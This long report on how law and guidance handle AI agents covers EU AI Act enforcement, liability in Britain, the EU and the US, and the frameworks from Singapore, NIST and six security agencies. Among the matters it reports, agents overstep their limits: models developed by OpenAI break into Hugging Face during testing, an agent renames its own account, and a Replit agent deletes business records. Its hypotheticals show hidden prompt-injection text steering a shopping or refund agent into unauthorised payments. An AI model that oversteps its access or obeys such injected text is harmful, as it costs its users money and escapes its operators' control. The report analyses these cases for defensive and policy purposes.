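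More frequent checks would need more people. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The nonprofit evaluator METR alone has about 30. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. At these salaries, the office may find it hard to keep people who can tell whether a company's account of its agent is accurate.

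National authorities will supervise most high-risk agents, including the Dublin company's. The AI Office will supervise an agent instead when one company makes both the agent and the model it is built on. Two office agents that do the same work could therefore have different regulators.

### How far guidelines can stretch the law

One argument for leaving the Act unchanged is that a law about agents would be hard to write because the term is still unsettled. A legal definition from 2024 might already exclude some current products, and companies could redesign others to avoid it. A law that applies to any AI system has neither problem, and officials can explain how it applies to a new kind of system much faster than legislators can amend it.

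Nannini and colleagues partly support this. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects, and hardly at all on how its software is arranged. A provider should therefore start by listing the external actions its agent can take, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it may affect, then use that list to work out which laws apply. This also answers part of the complaint about artifacts, since a provider would have to consider tools and permissions to make the list properly.

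They expect the coming standards to help as well. The risk management standard is meant to take account of a system's autonomy. The cybersecurity standard should address where to enforce limits on an agent's access, and they think this should happen outside the language model. But most of the drafts were confidential when they wrote, so these claims are partly predictions about what the standards will have to contain.

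A paper published in April 2026 complained that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since made some progress. Its transparency guidelines made a rule for chatbots usable for agents without changing the Act, and its draft guidelines on high-risk systems gave a reasonably clear answer about general office agents. Both are evidence that a general law can cover agents, at least where its wording allows it.

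Guidelines are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes about those on transparency, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. A court could still interpret the Act differently. Officials also can't use guidelines to give toolmakers duties that the Act doesn't contain, or to make the refund agent high-risk because it handles a lot of money. Those changes would require an amendment, which need not take years. The Omnibus went from proposal to adoption in about seven months, though its main effect was to give companies more time.

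The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has sought outside technical help to test their safety and security. According to the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented agents to its advisers on 16 November 2026 as a possible subject for their advice.

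## Who answers in law when an agent causes harm

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell or use agents, and regulators can fine companies that neglect those duties. But a fine goes to the state, not to the person whose money an agent has misspent. To recover that money, the victim needs a defendant and a claim under contract, negligence or product liability law.

### No agent to sue

AI agents have no legal personality, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. They can't own property or pay damages, so a court has to attribute what they do to a person or a company.

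In a 2024 small claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discounted fare after his flight. The tribunal took the airline's argument as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800.

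Moffatt could easily identify whom to hold responsible, because one company ran the chatbot on its own website. An agent's behaviour may depend on five parties. The model developer determines how easily hidden instructions can mislead the model. The agent's maker writes the harness and decides which limits it enforces. A tool supplier controls what the agent reads or which payment system it can reach. The deployer grants permissions, and the user sets the goal.

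Each party also knows only part of the risk. Reed and colleagues note that suppliers keep known weaknesses confidential and that some dangers arise only when their products work together, so a court may find that no single party could have foreseen and prevented the failure.

Liability also often depends on a defendant's state of mind, and courts do not recognise an agent as having one. *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, a paper published by the think tank Research ICT Africa, notes that legal frameworks usually require human intent, foreseeable harm or clear causation. Fraud and computer crime generally require intent. Negligence does not, but the harm must have been foreseeable, and Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable.

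Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. This weakens the argument that harm was unforeseeable because the agent's actions were unpredictable. Anyone can predict that an agent with a payment card may buy the wrong thing, even though nobody could have predicted that an agent would rename its own account "Alex Turner".

### The British regulators' answer

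British regulators hold that existing law already covers agents. On 8 October 2026 the data protection regulator, the ICO, said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about agents that had reached external systems during tests. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

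Neely (2026) points out in *AI agents* that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. Ten large developers have changed their data practices or promised to, and the ICO is checking whether they follow through. When it announced this, the ICO also acknowledged that the way developers now train models makes it technically hard to comply with data protection law, and said it was taking up the law's limits with the government.

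The ICO's main difficulty with agents is deciding who has which role. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. A shop that tells an agent to settle a refund has decided why to use the customer's data, but the agent chooses which files to open, within limits its maker designed. In an earlier report, the ICO listed the division between controllers and processors among the new risks. It also said organisations remain responsible for agents that they "develop, deploy or integrate", but this does not settle which of the three kinds of company has to answer for a particular mistake.

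Data protection law eases this problem for the victim. Someone harmed by a breach of that law can claim compensation, and if several companies are responsible for the same damage, any one of them can be made to pay all of it and then recover the others' shares. But these rules cover only misuse of personal data, so they may not help someone whose agent buys the wrong sofa.

The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the call's six themes included security, logging and who counts as a controller, and that the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

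On 30 October the ICO joined the regulators for competition (the CMA), financial services (the FCA) and communications (Ofcom) in a statement about personal agents, which act for individual consumers. The four work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. Loosemore, a former government digital official, sums up the message in the commentary *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, and especially to the companies that offer them to consumers.

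The regulators followed it on 16 November with a letter to the chancellor and other ministers. The DRCF (2026) published the letter along with the regulators' expectations of firms bringing personal agents to market. The regulators want those firms to talk to them before launch, and complained in a passage Loosemore quotes that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

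A week later the FCA set out its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This suggests the regulator expects agents that handle money to come from companies it has not traditionally supervised.

Co-ordination matters because one failure can fall under several regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data inside a streaming service, which could concern all four regulators. Co-ordination matters less to someone who wants a refund. The regulators can demand records and order changes, but insisting that the law applies doesn't settle how a bank, a software company and a model developer should split a loss. The FCA's Mills Review, which Reed and colleagues quote, acknowledged "a potential gap" between the outcomes of AI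 decisions and regulators' ability to identify a responsible party.

Loosemore also found that no senior official in the government had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. If an agent enters the wrong income on a benefits claim, the claimant may face a demand for repayment or an accusation of fraud. The consumer rules that help with a bad purchase would be of little use.

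### Europe's new product liability law

The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive. Member states must make the new version part of national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which the 1985 directive left unclear.

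The model developer could also be liable, because a model inside an agent can be a component, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The victim can claim the full amount from either. A manufacturer that still controls the software after the sale can also be liable for a defect that appears later, for example one caused by its failure to supply a security update.

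The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm.

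But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. The directive would not cover the business records that the Replit agent deleted, because Jason Lemkin used them professionally. Nor would it cover an agent wasting its owner's money, which lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning financial harm without injury or damage to property.

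Victims with other kinds of loss have to rely on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had shown that a defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

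The withdrawn directive would have helped rejected job applicants more than shoppers. A shopping agent is not normally high-risk, so the duty to disclose evidence would not have applied, and the presumption about causation would have applied only if a court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. But without the directive, 27 national systems are left to settle similar disputes in their own ways. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by its withdrawal and the case for trying again. The summer's break-ins also raised the question of who pays when a model causes harm before it is on the market. A directive about marketed products offers little help in such cases.

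### Negligence, products and agency in the United States

American victims mostly depend on state law. In a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused harm that the law compensates. Businesses that deploy agents are the obvious defendants, since they choose the agents' permissions. A claim against a model developer is harder, because the developer may owe no duty to a stranger who lost money. Most states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

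Product liability avoids some of the argument about carelessness, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that it developed around physical products, and agents are software. Courts have started to adapt. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That case involved a death, and a claim over a lost payment would still face the limits on recovering financial loss.

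Agency law makes a principal, such as an employer, responsible for what an agent does within the authority the principal gave it. The agent has to be a legal person, so software counts as a tool of the business that uses it. The company that supplies the software can still be an agent. Derek Mobley, a job applicant who says that screening tools rejected him unfairly, sued their supplier, Workday. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers.

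Treating the AI as a tool may be worse for businesses. A company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that a human agent exceeded their authority. AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI liability* reproduces a warning from the law firm DLA Piper that businesses deploying AI agents should not count on the same protection.

California has removed one version of that defence. Since 1 January 2026, its law AB 316 has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) reads the law as codifying a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, with liability falling on one or more of them.

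AB 316 does not create a new right to sue or make developers strictly liable. A defendant may still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame another company. Defendants who can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The law's practical effect will depend on how sceptical judges are of that argument and on whether the defendant had been warned about similar failures.

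### A coffee machine for £390

Suppose a British bank adds a shopping agent to its app. A start-up built the agent on a large developer's model and connected it to another company's browsing tool. A customer asks it to buy a coffee machine for no more than £150. The agent visits a review site that contains hidden instructions for agents to ignore the budget and order a £390 machine from one online shop. The agent orders it and pays with the customer's saved card.

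Whether the customer is bound by the purchase depends largely on what the shop knew. Reed and colleagues point to a model law on automated contracts from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, an honest shop that received an ordinary order could hold the customer to the purchase, but a shop that planted the hidden text could not. Countries can choose whether to adopt the rule.

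Courts have less evidence to use when a case depends on what the buyer's side was thinking. In 2020 Singapore's highest court decided a dispute over trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code, because the programs would always do what he had written. Nobody wrote the coffee machine purchase into the agent's code, so looking at what its programmers knew would reveal very little.

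The customer may not need to win that argument, because British consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, for any reason, and return the goods, though they may have to pay the postage. This resolves most mistaken orders from honest shops without anyone having to explain what the agent did. The right to cancel doesn't help with personalised goods, private sellers or a shop that has disappeared with the money.

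| Party | Possible claim | What the customer needs to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Cancellation, or fraud if it planted the text | An online sale, cancelled in time | The shop may be abroad or gone |
| Bank, as deployer | Unauthorised payment, or a careless service | The £150 limit and the £390 order | The bank may say the customer authorised the agent |
| Start-up that made the agent | Negligence | A missing safeguard that a careful company would have built | The loss is purely financial |
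| Model developer | Negligence | A model that was unreasonably easy to mislead | The loss is purely financial, and the developer is far removed from the customer |
| Browsing tool supplier | Negligence | A fault in the tool | The tool copied the page accurately |
| Author of the hidden text | Fraud | Who wrote it, and why | Finding them |

After the shop, the bank is the best party to claim against. British payment rules require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment promptly, but they class every payment as either approved by the customer or not. Here the customer approved purchases up to £150, and the agent made a different one. The bank could argue that the customer gave the agent a card and told it to buy something. The customer could reply that the bank's own service ignored a clear instruction. A trader that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and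 its terms and conditions can't remove that duty.

A fixed spending limit in the bank's software would have blocked the payment, whatever the model had read. The bank would find it hard to argue that this precaution was unreasonable, because British security officials have warned since 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. That warning strengthens the customer's case against the bank but weakens the case against the model developer, which can argue that no model on the market would have reliably resisted the injection.

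The start-up has no contract with the customer, and English courts rarely allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss between strangers. The bank could sue the start-up under their contract, and the start-up could then claim against the developer. How much each recovers depends on the contract terms. A large developer can cap its liability in a standard contract that a start-up has no power to negotiate, so the start-up or the bank could bear most of the loss even if the model was the weakest part of the system.

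The result would change if the model developer sold the agent directly, as Meta does with its personal agent, Muse. The developer would then also be the agent's maker and seller, and would have a contract with the customer.

The person who wrote the hidden text has the weakest defence but is the hardest to find. A prosecutor in England would not have to show that the text deceived a human, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine. A civil claim for deceit normally requires someone to have relied on the lie, so a court would have to decide whether a customer can rely on a statement that only an agent has read.

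American customers would face a similar argument with their banks. Federal rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised debit card payments, but generally not when the consumer gave the card details to the person who made the payment. The rules don't address a case where the consumer gave the details to software. Frankfurt Kurnit says it is also unsettled in America whether a customer whose agent clicked "accept" on a shop's terms received notice of them or gave informed consent.

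### Who holds the proof

To sue anyone but the shop, the customer needs records. The most useful would be the review page as it was that day, the text the agent received, the order it placed and the limits in force at the time. The customer probably has only the original request and a receipt. The start-up has the agent's log, the bank has the payment data, and the review site may have removed the hidden text within hours.

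*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) describes what the ICO asked companies about keeping such evidence. Its 30 requests covered logs that reveal tampering, identifiers for agents, and the separation of sessions. With a reliable identifier, the bank could show which agent placed the order. Separate sessions would rule out the instruction having come from another customer's task. Srinivasan wants legislators to require this kind of traceability before serious harm forces courts to improvise.

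Suing over £390 would not be worthwhile even with perfect records, because an expert who can read an agent's log may charge more than that. If the same page had misled 10,000 customers, their losses would total £3.9 million, which a regulator or a group claim might recover. The data protection and financial regulators could also demand the records, which is one advantage of the British approach for people with small losses.

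### Whether existing law is enough

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues that AI fits traditional liability principles better than people assume. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he rejects "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and favours specific refinements to tort law over an overhaul. He sees distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit third parties.

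How far liability should go depends partly on how an agent benefits people who don't pay for it. A company that has to pay for all the harm its product does, but can't charge for all the good, may withhold a product that would have done more good than harm. For example, an agent that finds flaws in free software helps millions of people who pay its maker nothing.

Others think the gaps are larger. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published by the law and policy site Just Security in December, identifies "essential legal liability gaps", especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published on the same site, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In earlier work, Weil argued that the law should treat developing advanced AI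 as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that companies pay for harm however careful they were. Weil also proposed extra damages after near misses, because a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for it.

The coffee machine example supports both sides. As Herbosch's argument would suggest, the customer has a decent chance of recovering the money from the shop or the bank under years-old rules. But the model developer will probably pay nothing. Whether that is a fault in the law depends on which company could have prevented the loss most cheaply. The bank and the start-up could have added a simple spending limit, and holding them liable gives them a good reason to do so.

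However, a deployer can't retrain a model that behaves recklessly. If deployers pay for the harm it causes and contracts protect the developer, the only company able to fix the model has less incentive to do so. Deployers could switch to a safer model, but most developers publish too little about their testing for deployers to choose well. The Research ICT Africa paper proposes holding service providers liable because they are often best placed to compensate victims. This would help victims, but it would make the developer liable only where the developer also provides the service.

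The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows that the law can leave a gap in liability even when one company both develops and runs an agent. OpenAI had developed the models that broke in and was testing them itself. The main American law against hacking applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without authorisation. A human employee who broke in on purpose could have faced prosecution, but OpenAI did not mean its models to do so. Negligence requires no intent, but Hugging Face's losses might have been purely financial, and courts often do not award damages for such losses in negligence cases.

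Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at an October discussion in Washington thought existing laws might not cover every risk from autonomous systems. The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Gaps in the law would make that difficult, because lawsuits can discipline developers only if victims have legal claims against them.

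Congress is drafting bills, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. Including users would also expose businesses that only deploy someone else's model, and they would need a way to find out what that model is likely to do.

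## Guidance and technical standards written for agents

To decide whether a bank was careless with its shopping agent, a court needs some idea of what a careful bank would have done. Governments began to publish advice on this in the first half of 2026, though companies don't have to follow it. In January, Singapore released a framework for organisations that use agents. In February, the United States started a programme of technical standards, and in May the six security agencies issued their guidance.

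Officials had practical reasons to begin with voluntary measures. A binding rule needs a definition that a court can apply, and officials had not agreed on what an agent is. They also expected good practice to change quickly. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised its framework after four months, much faster than most legislatures could amend a statute. NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had no choice, since they cannot fine a company that ignores their guidance.

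Governments also wanted companies to adopt agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes an approach that sets guardrails while leaving room for innovation. The American programme aims to have agents "widely adopted with confidence".

### What voluntary guidance can do

Voluntary guidance becomes binding when someone writes it into a contract. A hospital that buys an agent can require the supplier to give the agent its own login and record every tool it uses. A supplier that does not comply has broken the contract, even if the clause came from voluntary guidance. Government departments buy so much software that their tender conditions can change what suppliers offer other customers.

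IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in their contracts with suppliers. If a product lacks features such as logs of tool use, the framework advises the buyer to consider other products or give the agent less to do. This advice suits a bank better than a shop with ten employees, which has to accept a large supplier's standard terms or do without the product.

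Published guidance can also affect negligence cases by helping a claimant show that a company could have known about a risk and that a practical precaution existed. But a judge may find the guidance too demanding for a small business, or find that a company was careless despite following it. Some legislatures have explicitly linked guidance to liability. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's framework for AI risk and discover a violation through their own review.

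Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### Singapore's four parts

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

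The advice begins with limiting risk in advance. An organisation should consider how much harm a mistake could do, which depends on the agent's access to sensitive data, its power to change records and whether anyone could undo its actions. Mistakes are more likely when the task is complex, when the agent chooses its own steps and when it reads material from outside. The organisation should then give the agent as few tools and as little data as the task allows, write a fixed procedure for routine work, and plan how to take the agent offline. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route that untrusted text, such as a customer's email, could take through the system.

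IMDA next asks organisations to make people accountable. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and the staff who use them report problems. A person should approve irreversible, high-stakes or unusual actions.

The technical controls cover the agent's whole lifecycle. Testers should check whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions, and asks for approval when it should. They need to repeat the tests because an agent may behave differently each time it does the same task. The organisation should then release the agent gradually and set up alerts for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed tool calls.

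Users have responsibilities too, but the organisation has to inform and train them. It should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent is allowed to decide and which person to contact if it goes wrong. It should train employees in how agents fail. IMDA also warns that agents may take over the junior tasks through which new staff learn a job, leaving nobody with the skill to check the agents' work.

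### The refund agent under the framework

Suppose the shop's agent handles 300 refund claims a day, worth £40 on average, so that it normally pays out about £12,000. IMDA doesn't prescribe figures, but the shop could apply the four parts like this:

| Part of the framework | What the shop could do |
|---|---|
| Limiting risk in advance | The payment software refuses any refund above the price paid, sends money only to the original card and stops when the day's total reaches £15,000. The agent can read orders and the refund policy, but can't edit orders, see full card numbers or browse the web. |
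| Human accountability | One named manager answers for the agent. An employee approves every refund above £100, and any refund to a customer who has already had two that year. |
| Technical controls | Before launch, testers run 1,000 old claims several times each, some with hidden instructions added. The agent starts with claims under £20. Three failed payments in a row pause it. |
| User responsibility | Each email states that an agent wrote it and gives a contact at the shop. Staff learn the agent's common mistakes and settle some claims themselves each week. |

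The limits on money belong in the payment software, where they apply whatever the model has read. The attacker who hid a line demanding £6,000 for a £60 kettle would then get £60 at most. The £100 approval threshold alone would be much weaker, because an attacker could get £6,000 through sixty refunds of £100.

The threshold saves staff time. If 20 of the 300 claims are above £100 and each takes three minutes to review, an employee spends an hour a day on them. Reviewing all 300 would take 15 hours, or about two full-time jobs. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale.

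However, most of these limits protect the shop. They don't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, so the shop should also have someone check a sample of refusals. IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and an organisation may tolerate a risk more easily when its customers bear it.

IMDA published version 1.5 of its agentic AI governance framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, lists multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias among the subjects of the new practices and case studies. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the revision draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, and the case studies involve companies including PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google. Case studies can show that a company managed to follow the advice, but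 they are weaker evidence that the advice works, since companies have little reason to volunteer their failures. Workday, for example, is defending a lawsuit by Derek Mobley over the screening tools it supplies.

### The American standards initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST argues that people will be slow to adopt agents they can't rely on or connect to other systems.

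NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out three lines of work. The first is to help industry write standards, by identifying gaps and publishing voluntary guidelines, and to promote American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is to support open protocols for connecting agents, while the National Science Foundation funds work on the protocols' security. The third is research into agents' security and identity, including security tests that customers could use to compare products.

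Shared protocols save a lot of work. If ten shops wanted their agents to deal with ten delivery firms, and each pair needed its own connection, engineers would have to build 100 connections. With a shared protocol, each of the 20 companies would build one. But a flaw in the protocol could affect all 20, which is a good reason to combine work on connecting agents with work on securing them.

The initiative started with two consultations. In January the center had issued a request for information on how to secure agents, with answers due by 9 March. In its response, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, described a gap between the detailed control that agents and their users expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. The other consultation, open until 2 April, was about identity.

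### How an agent could prove whom it acts for

The easiest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's password, which NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* calls a common pattern. If an employee lends the refund agent a login, the shop's records show the employee making every payment. The agent can also do everything the employee can, and the shop can't cut off either one's access without cutting off the other's.

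Developers often instead use an API key, a secret code that gives access to a service. People often leave these keys unprotected in settings files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose to adapt existing standards so that each agent has an identity of its own, linked to the person it works for. At the shop, this could work as follows:

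1. The shop registers the agent and gives it a private cryptographic key. A framework called SPIFFE already does this for other software.
2. The employee in charge of refunds signs in and authorises the agent to handle them.
3. When a claim arrives, the agent applies to an authorisation server, which issues an access token under a standard called OAuth. This token is a short-lived digital pass, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. It names the employee and the agent, and permits one refund of up to £60 on one order within five minutes.
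4. The agent sends the token to the payment service and signs the request with its private key. A thief who copied the token could not use it without the key.
5. The payment service checks the signature, the amount and the time, makes the payment, and records that the agent acted for the employee.

IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The same should apply when one agent passes work to another. NIST points to a specification, Transaction Tokens, meant to narrow authority at each step.

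This resembles Norm Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which the right to use a file is passed along with the request. The token proves who made a request and on whose authority, but an agent misled by a hidden instruction can still provide that proof. The shop is safer only if the authorisation server checks the order before setting the £60 limit. If the server issued any token the agent requested, an attacker could make the agent request one with a higher limit.

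Several problems remain unsolved. IMDA notes that current systems usually assume fixed permissions and a single user, but an agent may serve several people with different permissions or create other agents. Booth and colleagues asked for ideas on how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

They also restricted the project to agents inside organisations, at least at first. The project therefore does not yet help a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent, as in the case of the £390 coffee machine. NIST says that work on linking consumers' agents to their identities is at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

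### What followed the February launch

The identity paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It was still inviting comments in November. The centre plans to build example systems in its laboratories and publish a practical guide, but so far companies have mostly had explanations of the problem.

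Related work has moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. A second blog post on agents, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. President Trump ordered departments in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), so American documents from this autumn may use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI".

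The most substantial new document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and several correspond closely to what went wrong in the summer's break-ins. Under these practices, developers should tell agents exactly what is in scope, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and expect their own agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in the surrounding systems.

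The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed them. The agencies also recommend that companies set criteria for near misses, which California's incident rules largely leave out, and notify affected parties and the government of incidents. They can't require companies to report, whereas California can penalise those that fail to.

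### What the six security agencies recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners issued in May covers security in much more detail than Singapore's. It recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic identity and appear in a trusted registry, and that systems refuse access to any agent not listed there. Systems should check permission for each request and issue temporary credentials for powerful actions. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs of its actions.

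Some of this advice would have prevented the failures in the agencies' own scenarios. Checking permissions again for each request would have blocked the attacker who took over the scheduling component, and a person would have reviewed the insider's request to delete firewall logs before anything was deleted.

The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. They are cautious partly because they believe current evaluations may miss critical problems, making it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

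Read strictly, this rules out the refund agent because it moves money and reads customers' personal data. The shop could still have the agent collect the facts and draft a decision, then have an employee make the payment.

But the agencies don't define "low-risk", and some of their other advice would be needed only for riskier work. For example, they recommend that high-stakes actions should need the agreement of several agents as well as a person's approval. The agencies probably expect many organisations to ignore the low-risk restriction and want those organisations to take precautions anyway.

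### Governments as users of agents

Governments are among the organisations that have gone beyond low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies acknowledge at the start of their guidance that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". In January 2026 the US defence department published an AI strategy that included agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. The same month, the British government announced that Anthropic would help it build an agent to guide jobseekers, whose circumstances can be sensitive, through public services.

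Some basic controls are also missing. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing the identity of agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). An agent from one department may therefore have no standard way to prove its identity to another department.

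Different standards for the state and for business can be reasonable. A defence ministry may accept risks for military advantage that a shop has no reason to take, and it employs security specialists whom a shop can't afford. But procurement is one of the main ways voluntary guidance gains force, and here it weakens that guidance. A supplier that receives cautious advice from the NSA and an order for battle-planning agents from the NSA's parent, the defence department, will probably pay more attention to the order.

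### Three approaches compared

| | Singapore's framework | US standards initiative | Six agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Organisations that deploy agents | Industry, standards bodies and, for the identity project, large organisations | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry, including developers |
| What counts as agentic | Systems that plan over several steps to reach a goal, using agents | Systems that decide and act with limited supervision to reach complex goals | Systems of one or more agents that rely on an AI model to decide and act |
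| Strictness | Risky uses allowed, with limits and approval | Few requirements so far | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
| Enforcement | None, though other laws apply | None | None |

All three definitions cover the refund agent, but they differ on borderline cases. Booth and colleagues exclude systems that only look up documents to improve an answer, whereas IMDA gives web search as an example of an agent's action.

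The disagreement over strictness matters more. Singapore would let the shop automate payments within limits, but the six agencies apparently would not. The agencies' position is safer, but a company that finds it unrealistic may ignore the rest of their advice too. Singapore's position is easier to follow, but it depends much more on the controls working, especially the person who approves the exceptions.

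### When people approve by habit

Approval steps fail when people stop reading what they approve. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack on the phone messages that many services use to confirm logins. Criminals who have stolen a password trigger the message repeatedly until the user taps "allow" to make it stop. Someone supervising an agent that keeps asking for permission can develop the same habit, even when there is no attacker.

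Because the records show that a person authorised the payment, the employee who approved it may take the blame for a decision they never really made. NIST also warns that agents which ask people for information during a task may ask for passwords and then use them to impersonate the user.

The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. IMDA would reserve approval for important checkpoints, and the agencies insist that designers or operators choose these checkpoints, because an agent that decides when to ask could choose not to. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions at the start. This replaces many interruptions with one decision, but the person decides before the agent has read anything that might mislead it. A flight plan therefore gives protection only if software also blocks actions outside the plan.

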